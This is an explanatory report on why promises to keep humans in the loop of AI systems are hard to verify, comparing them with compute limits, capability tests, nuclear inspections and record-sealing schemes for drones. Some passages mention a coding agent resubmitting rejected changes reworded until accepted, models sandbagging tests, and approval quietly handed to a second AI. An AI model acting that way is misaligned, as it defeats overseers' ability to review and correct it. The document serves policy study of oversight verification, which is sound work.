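# Why commitments to keep humans in the loop are hard to verify

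## What does a promise to keep humans in the loop commit anyone to?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people review, approve or correct what an AI system does. AI companies and governments have promised to maintain it as their systems take over more work, in fields as different as software development and nuclear command. An *oversight commitment* is a promise by a company or state to keep at least a stated degree of oversight. *Verification* means gathering evidence that lets someone who does not trust the promiser judge whether the promise holds. Verification requires a promise specific enough for evidence to count against it. Few existing promises are that specific, because "a human in the loop" can describe very different arrangements.

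### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose an AI company runs a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software with little help. The company has the agent work on its training software, the code that turns data and computing power into the next model. This is *internal deployment*, a company's use of its own AI systems in-house, often before public release. The agent finds a slow routine and writes a faster one.

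If a human is *in the loop*, the new routine waits until an engineer approves it. If a human is *on the loop*, the agent adds the routine to the training software without waiting for approval, while an engineer watches the stream of changes and can stop or reverse any of them. If humans are *out of the loop*, the agent makes the change and nobody watches closely enough to intervene, though people set the goal beforehand and may read a log afterwards. When the engineer goes to lunch, a change waits for the engineer's return if a human is in the loop, but goes ahead unwatched if a human is on the loop.

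These labels leave a lot out. Most schemes that rank machines by autonomy describe a single cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, with people either inside or outside it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that such schemes direct attention to deciding and acting, but that most of the failures critics describe arise in orienting, when a person has to understand the situation.

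The label also depends on where someone draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. A manager can describe the same setup as an automated line plus a separate human check, or as one system with a human in the loop. The coding agent can also be described in either way. Suppose it makes two thousand changes in a week, and an engineer signs off the resulting software on Friday, before training starts. The company can truthfully report that a human approves every training run, and a critic can truthfully report that two thousand changes went in without approval.

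### Degrees of oversight

A company that requires human approval of every change can still vary the share of changes that people review, the time they spend on each, how much they understand, and whether they have the power to refuse. Together these make up the *degree of oversight*.

A company can cut its review hours by checking fewer changes or by spending less time on each. Suppose its AI agent proposes 400 changes a day and a careful review takes half an hour. Reviewing every change carefully would take 200 hours a day, or 25 engineers working eight hours each. The company could get that down to 20 hours by carefully reviewing one change in ten, or by reviewing every change for three minutes. With three-minute reviews, its records would still show a human approval beside every change, so someone who only counted approvals couldn't tell them from careful reviews.

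Understanding is harder to measure than time. Manheim and Homewood say an overseer generally needs to know the system's inputs and outputs, its components and how they interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) call approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless". They cite a report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. Under the definition behind that figure, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, and a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". All of that 26% therefore has a human approver, at least on paper, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require the approver to understand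 the work.

A reviewer may have time and knowledge but lack the power to refuse. Manheim and Homewood describe automated systems that include a person as a formality but aren't built to respect that person's judgement. The coding agent might resubmit a rejected change, slightly reworded, until somebody accepts it, or a manager with a deadline might overrule the engineer. Oversight that falls low enough on any of these scales becomes *nominal oversight*, in which a person is formally in the loop but has no real chance to understand or refuse.

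### What companies and states have promised

The promise that bears most directly on the coding agent comes from scientists, who have no power to carry it out. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between researchers from several countries, produced a list of "red lines" in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out AI systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". The same red line covers an AI system that builds new ones at least as capable as itself, so it applies to an agent that rewrites training software. The statement doesn't specify whether a human must approve each change or sign off once per model. The scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, who received it warmly, according to *Scientists Call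 For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, though a warm reception falls short of adoption.

The Beijing signatories set no numerical threshold for human approval, but they asked for methods to make the red lines operational before AI systems came close to crossing them. They proposed thresholds for computing power and capability above which developers would have to register their models with governments. They also wanted an international audit of each country's rules. The statement therefore outlines a system of checks, but those checks would first cover things other than human approval.

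OpenAI's nearest equivalent is looser. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, set out the company's plans in *Built for broad benefit* on 8 June 2026. They wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and that such a future would be dangerous. The Decoder, which quoted that line in its headline, took the post as a retreat, since OpenAI had earlier aimed for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki now expected AI systems to do "a significant fraction" of the research by then, working with human staff.

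Because of the word "entirely", a company could automate 99% of its research without breaking that promise. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The company also reported strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028, one that could set its own research questions with less human supervision. The difficulty with the June post is that none of this contradicts it. The 3.1 figure measures labour, not how much of the agents' work anyone read. Altman and Pachocki named no minimum for human review and nobody to check it, though they did call for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts.

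The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) does provide for a checker. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the fullest account of the text, each company is to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team confirm that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports.

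Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls on the capabilities and alignment of its models are "operating as intended", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats singled out. The reported text doesn't require a human to approve anything. A company could have a second AI system do all the review of its coding agent's changes and still pass, as long as that was what the company intended. The reported text also doesn't provide for *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Accord but called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's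 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Military promises have a longer history, and people have thought harder about their wording. In debates over autonomous weapons, campaigners and some diplomats came to demand *meaningful human control*. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for delegates to United Nations talks, traced the demand to two premises. The first is that a machine that applies force without any human control is broadly unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising control in any substantive sense. The second premise excludes many arrangements that would pass as keeping a human in the loop.

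Roff and Moyes then listed what human control depends on:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context;
- timely human action, and the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes offered these as working tools and left the thresholds open. They wrote that "timely" might mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they expected the choice of where to draw the line to be political. The campaign group Article 36, which Moyes helped to run, had asked for control "over individual attacks". That wording at least gives an outsider something to check, since someone with full access could in principle ask who controlled each attack. Other parties used the phrase differently. Roff and Moyes also left open how far in advance a state could program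 human control into a weapon, so a state could argue that it exercised control years before an attack, when it programmed the weapon. They did not name an inspector, and they observed that much of what people know about existing autonomous weapons is classified or speculative.

The two most powerful states have since made promises of their own. When President Biden and President Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The promise is helpfully narrow, since it covers one decision about one class of weapon.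 But a president who decided in four minutes on the advice of an automated warning system would arguably have kept it. The readout contains no measure of control and no provision for anyone to check.

A broader understanding followed in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the public knows it mainly through the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two versions from the same interview. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These promises differ because a general who approves a campaign and leaves every strike in it to software satisfies the second but breaks the first. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans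 in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work, and Bessent described no means of verifying it.

Unlike all of these, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is law, with public authorities to enforce it. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a category built around uses such as hiring and credit scoring that does not obviously include a coding agent inside an AI company. Developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do. Bodkin and colleagues judge that how much overseers must understand is "not well specified". Manheim and Homewood similarly criticise the Act's oversight requirements in general, arguing that legislators assumed oversight works, did not clearly define it, and so left standards bodies to settle what it means. Having an enforcer that can demand documents is a large advantage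 over a presidential handshake, but the enforcer has no agreed level of understanding to enforce.

A promise that an outsider could test would have to be much more specific. For the coding agent, it might require an engineer to spend at least ten minutes on every change to the training software before it takes effect, and forbid anyone from overruling a refusal. That specifies the unit of review, the share reviewed, the time spent and the power to refuse. It still doesn't ensure that the engineer understands the change, since someone can look at a screen for ten minutes and follow none of it. This is partly why it is appealing to promise something else, such as a speed limit on AI development.

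### Why rivals cheat, and what verification is for

Keeping an oversight commitment takes up engineers' time and slows development. In the example above, full review occupies 25 engineers and makes the agent wait for them. A rival that made the same promise but quietly reviews only one change in ten frees about 22 of those engineers for other work, and its training software improves sooner. Breaking the commitment while others keep it is *defection*. This case is *partial defection*, because the rival has reduced its oversight without ending it. The temptation to defect grows with the agents' output. Anthropic has predicted, in a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, that human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development" if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Only the defector benefits from the extra speed, but an accident with a poorly supervised system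 could hurt everybody. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and Altman and Pachocki call the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape". A company can also defect without bad faith. Even if it would gladly keep the promise alongside an honest rival, it has a reason to break it once it suspects that the rival already has.

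Verification therefore has to both deter cheating and reassure those who comply. Deterrence works when a party expects to lose more from being caught cheating than it would gain before then. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that an international body could set standards for verification, with penalties such as the loss of access to markets. Reassurance depends on what compliant parties can believe about their rivals, and it can fail even where the penalties look adequate.

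If an inspection catches a cheater one time in three and the penalty is four times what the cheater gains, cheaters lose more than they gain on average. But an honest company that thought there was a 50% chance its rival was cheating should lower that estimate only to 40% when the rival passes, because honest companies always pass and cheaters pass two times in three. The honest company can still relax if it is confident that its rival fears the penalty. Otherwise, a 40% chance of falling behind a cheater may be enough to make it cut its own reviewers.

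## Why are limits on computing power or capability easier to check?

How often inspections catch cheaters depends on the evidence that cheaters cannot avoid leaving. Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns limits whose violations leave more evidence than violations of an oversight commitment do. A *compute limit* caps the computing power a developer may use, usually as a total number of arithmetic operations in one training run, the long computation that produces a model. Inspectors can look for the chips, the building that houses them, the electricity they draw and the paperwork from their sale. A *capability limit* forbids developers to build or release a model that can do certain things, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Inspectors can check this by giving the model tasks and seeing how it performs.

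A commitment to keep humans in the loop is about how people oversee a system across thousands of decisions. To check it, an inspector would have to judge how much oversight each decision received, or at least each decision in a fair sample.

| | Compute limit | Capability limit | Oversight commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical trace | Large: chips, buildings, cooling, power lines | Small: a file of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Almost none: log entries, and people at desks |
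| Scarce inputs | Advanced chips, electricity, money | The same for a new model, far less for improving an existing one | Reviewers' time, which a cheater saves |
| Time needed to violate | Months, plus any time to buy chips and build | Days to months | Minutes |
| Can a test reveal a violation? | Partly: inspectors can count chips, but checking what the chips compute is harder | Yes, if the model shows the forbidden ability; if it doesn't, the test proves little | Not by testing the model; inspectors need records and staff |
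| Who holds the evidence? | The developer, but also chip makers, power companies, customs offices and anyone with a satellite | The developer holds the model; testers with access can produce their own evidence | The developer and its staff |

Limits on computing power are probably easier to check mainly because computing requires scarce inputs. A developer that breaks such a limit has to pay for chips and power, and large purchases attract attention. Breaking an oversight commitment involves spending less, so there would be no suspicious purchases to find.

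### 29,000 chips or one setting

Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. That is ten times the figure that Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, gave for the most powerful systems of 2024. Suppose each chip does an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which allows for the time it spends waiting for data. The run then needs:

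10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

A developer could supply these with 29,000 chips running for 100 days. If each chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. The developer could use fewer chips, but the run would take proportionally longer. With 2,900 chips, which would be much easier to hide, it would take 1,000 days, or nearly three years.

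Suppose the same developer has promised that an engineer will approve every experiment and code change its coding agent proposes during the run. At 400 proposals a day, that makes 40,000 approvals over the 100 days. The developer could end human approval by changing a setting so that a second AI system approves the proposals. This would require no new chips, buildings or purchases, and the 29,000 chips would still draw about 40 megawatts. Their power use might become slightly steadier because experiments would no longer wait overnight for an engineer, but hiring a night shift would have the same effect.

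### What outsiders could find

Governments could start looking for large stocks of chips without anyone's permission. Wasil and colleagues list five methods that need little or no access to the suspected country: satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, electricity monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They note that economists have checked China's reported growth for exaggeration by comparing it with the country's energy use. Similarly, analysts who knew how much electricity a data centre received could estimate how many operations it performed. All five methods have weaknesses. A violator could put the data centre underground, pump its heat into a large body of water, place it inside a power plant or pay for it through shell companies. Coarse energy measurements may also reveal only large violations. Still, a violator would have to evade all five methods at once, and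 a 40-megawatt site leaves traces that each method could detect.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret buildings, because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. Inspectors could begin immediately by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that they stay there. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes requiring the leading chip producers to hand over their production and sales records, which auditors would compare with the chips each country declares.

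These methods work because chips are finite. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that the more of a known stock inspectors can account for in permitted work, the less remains for forbidden work. Secret chip production would make this count wrong, though a country that spends heavily on its known production has less money and talent left for a hidden factory. Electricity would be a worse thing to count because it has so many other uses, and algorithms and data would be worse because they take up very little space. For these reasons, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its whole framework on chips.

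Knowing that a developer has 29,000 chips doesn't establish what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to find out: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people could start soonest. It will probably be possible to circumvent the hardware methods until engineers improve them substantially.

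Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler tool, a cap on the data that can flow in and out of a small group of chips. The chips could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but couldn't efficiently join a big training run spread over many groups. However, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes, after about a week's investigation, that current prototypes of such tools would probably be ineffective.

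Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. (They were more pessimistic about rules on AI-enabled weapons.) Compute limits are therefore easier to check mainly because outsiders can set an upper bound on what a developer could be doing. Methods for checking how a developer uses the chips it is allowed to own are still being researched.

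To check a capability limit, the inspector has to be sure of testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the code and weights under test match those that the developer trained or deployed. Secure hardware could run a test program that both sides had approved, without revealing the developer's weights or the tester's questions. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted such confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could hack current versions of the hardware.

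Few of these methods would help check the 40,000 approvals. Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods, including five that need inspectors on site or special chips. Only two would readily show who approved an experiment: whistleblowers, and inspections of AI developers that include staff interviews and document audits. The other eight concern chips, buildings, power or money.

Baker and colleagues restrict their survey to rules that a treaty could state as measurable properties of models, data or code. That would include a rule that every code change must carry a signed approval, but not a rule that the engineer must understand the change. Harack and colleagues set the more basic condition that a promise is verifiable in theory only if keeping or breaking it leads to evidence another party could learn of. They therefore leave out agreements that are solely about mental states such as beliefs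 and intentions. An oversight commitment isn't solely about mental states, since time and the power to refuse leave some outward signs, but the understanding it calls for is a mental state.

Staff may be better sources than machines here. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes would be well suited to revealing whether most employees follow security practices that plainly affect their daily work. Human review plainly affects daily work too. If 25 engineers spent all day reading an agent's code and then stopped, all 25 would know, and one of them might talk. Money can help. Wasil and colleagues cite three people who received $83 million between them under an American reward scheme for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' funds. A gradual change would be harder to report, because an engineer whose reviews shrink from thirty minutes to twenty may think they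 have just become faster with practice.

### What carries over from nuclear weapons

Nuclear arms control offers the longest record of rivals checking each other. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three kinds of agreement. Under non-proliferation treaties, countries declare their nuclear material, and international inspectors measure it and monitor the facilities. Under arms limitation treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) tracked each other's weapons by satellite and, under some treaties, by visiting bases. For test bans, a network of about 300 stations detects the sound waves and airborne particles that nuclear explosions produce.

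Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind. The sample is small, because each system faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and it omits any violations that nobody discovered. Weaker systems did fail. Inspectors of civilian nuclear programmes at first focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Governments greatly strengthened the system after Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

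Baker is cautiously optimistic about inspecting AI chips, because states have accepted similar burdens before. Nearly all of them agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the two superpowers told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker roughly calculates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections do, or less. This optimism depends on engineers developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and on states setting up a limited system early that they could expand later, as they did with nuclear inspections. Baker also applies the lesson only to training that uses thousands of specialised chips.

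The history of undeclared nuclear facilities suggests that secret violations would be harder to detect for oversight commitments than for limits on chips. A secret enrichment plant needs a building, machines and uranium. For a company that has promised human approval of an AI agent's code changes, the equivalent could be a second copy of the training code that the agent changes without review. Making the copy takes little time and uses up nothing an inspector could have counted.

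Nuclear inspectors also had something to measure. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a treaty banned, from the SS-25, which was allowed and looked identical from the outside. They argue that AI lacks an equivalent measurement that independent experts could check against an objective standard and that would expose a harmful system before it did harm. This seems right about human oversight, because no instrument can measure how carefully a person considered an approval, but too pessimistic about compute limits, since inspectors can count chips and meter electricity.

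Even good instruments leave room for dispute. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each government had to decide how much doubt to accept. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Negotiators of an oversight commitment would start with more doubt, because a missing human approval produces no physical signal like the tremor from an explosion. Strong verification also doesn't ensure that a treaty lasts. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, had one of the strongest verification systems in Baker's review, and it expired in February 2026.

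### When permitted and forbidden uses look alike

Daley draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who link the prospects for arms control to two properties of a technology. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones or, more generally, forbidden uses from permitted ones. *Integration* is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. When forbidden and permitted uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. When the technology is widely integrated, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Control is hardest when a technology has both problems, because states then need intrusive inspections that are too risky for them to allow.

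Missiles in fixed silos are large, stationary and easy to recognize. Biotechnology is much harder to control. As Daley points out, the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets.

It can become easier or harder over time to tell a permitted activity from a banned one. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and asked for on-site inspections, because Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos while space rockets still flew from well-known launch centres, so the two countries could tell them apart by satellite and agreed limits without on-site inspections. A developer could try something similar by requiring a physical key, held by a named engineer, for every approval. Human approvals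 would then look different from automatic ones, unless engineers left their keys plugged in.

Daley places a large training cluster between the missile silo and the fermenter in how hard it is to monitor. Outsiders can find it because it needs power, cooling and chips from a concentrated supply chain. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could therefore learn how quickly a rival can mobilise computing power and how it organises its most valuable work. Daley expects a cycle in which states restrict access for fear of spying, the restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and politicians at home cite that doubt to demand more access.

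Human approval is harder to detect than a limit on computing power or capability, and checking it would expose more confidential information. An experiment runs on the same chips and gives the same results whether an engineer or software approved it, and the only difference may be a single field in a log. Because coding agents work throughout a company, an inspector who read the logs containing the approvals would also see research plans, unreleased products and security weaknesses.

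### How far the contrast holds

Compute limits weaken with time. Suppose that each year, better algorithms halve the number of operations needed for a given capability. After two years, a developer could match the 29,000-chip run with about 7,200 chips over 100 days. After four years, it would need about 1,800 chips and 2.5 megawatts, even if chips hadn't improved. Baker and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent violations of a fixed limit indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences.

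A developer can also split training across several sites. Six sites with 5,000 chips each would draw only 7 megawatts per site. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of about this size could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres as well. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities by using more computation while they work on an answer, which involves no new training run to detect. For these reasons, Daley defends monitoring training compute in the near term, but not treating it as a permanent proxy for capability.

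Capability tests can understate what a model can do. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can easily prove it has an ability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one may take a lot of evidence of different kinds. They list sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability, among the open problems of testing. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer might recognise an inspector's questions to its public model and fake the results. Tests on public products also miss models that a company uses only in-house, so the coding agent could rewrite training software for months without any outsider having the chance to test it.

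Oversight may be easier to check than the 40,000 approvals suggest. The AI Frontiers article proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could question employees, check how long agents work without a person, and make sure AI systems don't start training runs by themselves. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, according to the article, which means much of the evidence exists. Inspectors with that much access might well notice if engineers stopped approving anything.

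The loss of secrets is a serious drawback, though. The article treats it as tolerable because rival states can steal the secrets anyway. A government or company that disagrees will refuse, but it would have much less reason to refuse a count of its chips.

Small violations of a compute limit are also probably less harmful than small violations of an approval requirement. A developer could exceed the compute limit by 10% by running its 29,000 chips for ten extra days. Baker and colleagues caution that violations of this size may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise, but a slightly longer run probably yields only a slightly better model, so failing to detect it matters little. If the developer skips 10% of its approvals, 4,000 changes and experiments go ahead without review, and a single one of them could do serious damage.

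Checking formal approval differs from checking a compute limit mostly in degree. Inspectors need access for both, and a compute limit becomes harder to check from outside as the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls. But an inspector who has found all of a developer's chips can rule out any training run too large for them, while counting reviewers can't rule out a violation. A headcount could expose a breach if only five engineers were reviewing 400 changes a day, because they wouldn't have time to do it carefully. Twenty-five engineers would have time, but they might spend it on something else. An inspector would have to question them to find out whether they understood what they approved.

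## Why does passing an inspection say little about the following week?

Even if the engineers answered an inspector's questions well on Monday, the company could stop asking for their approval on Tuesday. How long an inspection result stays useful depends largely on the *switching time*, the time a party takes to move from compliance to violation or back. Suppose inspectors have found all of a developer's chips and counted only 2,900, a tenth of what the 100-day training run described above would need. The developer would have to buy, install and power the rest before starting, so the inspectors can be confident that no such run will finish in the next three months. An inspector who sees engineers approving an agent's changes can't be as confident that the approvals will continue for even the next hour.

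People who want to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human input, have worked on this problem since at least 2013. Their best answer is to check what people did each time the weapon acted, instead of inspecting the weapon itself.

### One drone, two ways to attack

About 40 countries have armed drones, according to Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*. Typically, a remote operator watches video from the drone and decides what to attack. An on-board computer could make the same decision in a fraction of a second, which would be a large advantage against an equally capable enemy. Altmann, a physicist and peace researcher, considers what would happen if states banned attacks that the computer decides on and still allowed attacks that the operator decides on. The argument has four steps:

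1. The same drone can attack in either way, so inspectors learn little by looking at it. A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, because inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and mounting points under the wings. But too many countries already own armed drones and won't give them up soon.
2. The only difference is in the control software, which either requires a human command before an attack or doesn't.
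3. Armed forces would consider an inspection of that software much too intrusive.
4. Even if they allowed it, and the software passed, they could quickly load a different version after the inspectors left.

Altmann concludes that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a drone can't attack by itself. The fourth step matters most for oversight commitments, because even a government open enough to let inspectors read its code could change that code the next day. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds that even clearly written software can be difficult to interpret, and that a state might deliberately obscure it.

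*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) notes that autonomy can be "just a setting" on a weapon that otherwise takes remote commands. Building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. Kallenborn also describes a March 2021 United Nations report alleging that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could do such things. Inspecting another Kargu-2 could hardly have settled the dispute, because it would at most have confirmed an ability that the agency head had already largely conceded.

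The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence, reached a similar conclusion in its final report in March 2021. The report's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" and said states had no feasible way to show one another whether a particular weapon was autonomous. Foreign inspectors would need access to the weapon's code at short notice, and NSCAI thought states were unlikely to agree to that because it would put the security of their weapons at risk. Altmann's fourth step implies that even this access would only reveal which version was running during the visit.

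A system can be switched to autonomous operation only if someone has already built that mode. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, think conversion could be as simple as "throwing a (software) switch" for a weapon that can already find, track and prioritise targets. But they expect that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development, including large tests in which the weapons operate alone, and that a state would struggle to hide this work. Inspectors or spies might therefore get some warning. Commercial coding agents give no such warning because they already come with a setting for running without human approval.

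### Checking the attack instead of the weapon

Gubrud and Altmann propose to solve this problem by requiring an accountable person to decide on every attack. An international treaty body would check the attacks afterwards, using records that each state makes and keeps. The state would have to show that a drone did not act alone, even if it could have.

The scheme relies on a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the code, so a state can hand over the code immediately without revealing what it recorded.

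Combining the 2013 paper with Altmann's later account, the procedure is as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands given, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records who the operator and the responsible commander were, perhaps using physical keys without which the weapon won't work. The drone separately records when it fired.
2. A device at the control station stores a hash of the station's record, with the time of the attack command. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box", because its hardware and software would be public. A second glass box on the drone stores a hash of the drone's own record, with the time of firing.
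3. Immediately after the attack, the control station's glass box sends its hash and time stamp to the one on the drone. The command has to come before the shot, and the presence of the code on the drone is evidence that the two were in contact.
4. The treaty body collects the codes during inspections or over a secure link. The full records stay with the state.
5. Months later, when the information no longer helps an enemy, the treaty body asks for the full records of certain attacks. It calculates the hashes again and compares them with the codes it already holds.

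Suppose an operator gives a command at 14:02:10 on 3 March and the drone fires three seconds later. In September the treaty body asks for the record. If the video shows that the operator wasn't at the controls, the state can't substitute a better one, because the new file wouldn't match the original's hash. The state could claim to have lost the file, but it would look guilty if it did so often.

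In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann proposed asking for records only when there was enough evidence to suspect a violation. Gubrud's 2014 article added a possible quota of random requests, and Altmann's 2024 version includes both. Random requests are an improvement because a state can't know in advance which attacks it will have to account for. How many requests are enough is a sampling question, discussed later. Drones that destroy themselves in an attack would need to send their data to the control station beforehand.

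Altmann expects the cost to be negligible compared with the cost of the weapons, because armed forces already routinely record remote attacks. The main obstacle is a lack of political will. The scheme is still a concept, and Altmann says researchers need to study systematically how states might cheat.

This addresses the problem of switching time well, because inspectors don't have to predict which software a drone will run next week. Next week's attacks will produce their own records. It is also compatible with most of what NSCAI said about verification, which concerned whether states could prove what a weapon is rather than how someone used it. The two sides disagree more about the rule itself. NSCAI thought that requiring a person to authorise every step of a lethal attack was "neither realistic nor desirable", and that once a person has authorised an attack on a group of targets, the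 weapon can complete the remaining steps alone. Gubrud and Altmann want a human decision for each use of force. States would have to agree on what counts as one attack before any record could show that a person had decided on it.

### What sealed records leave out

A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed since somebody sealed it, but not that every attack has a file. Gubrud and Altmann would make states register all their remotely operated weapons and let inspectors examine the glass boxes periodically. A state could still keep some drones off the register, just as some countries have hidden nuclear facilities. If one of those drones attacks, the treaty body has no code on file for the attack and doesn't know that one is missing.

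Inspectors would have to learn about the attack from other sources. Altmann suggests witnesses and internet searches, and Kallenborn suggests wreckage. Russia and Ukraine have built and fielded more than a million drones and lost a great many, so investigators in a similar war would have plenty to examine. They might recover flight logs, images and video. According to Kallenborn, an apparent inability to receive remote commands is strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously, and the lack of a specialised AI chip is strong evidence that it couldn't have. A drone with both a radio link and an AI chip could have operated either way, and a state that wanted to cheat would presumably build that kind.

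Drones' behavior can also reveal that they are autonomous. A drone might react faster than any person could, or hundreds might adapt together to events when there couldn't be enough operators to coordinate them. But drones following preprogrammed GPS routes can look similar, and arms controllers worry much less about that kind of autonomy. Sophisticated military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Kallenborn thinks forensics could deter the worst uses of autonomous weapons, but doesn't expect it to stop all use.

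Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. It is even harder to prove that the person thought about it and didn't merely click. Their proposed standards require the commander to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and otherwise to hold fire. The records would help somewhat in checking this, because they include what the operator saw and when the command followed. An inspector would notice an operator who approved thirty targets in a minute, but not one who looked at the screen for twenty seconds while thinking about something else.

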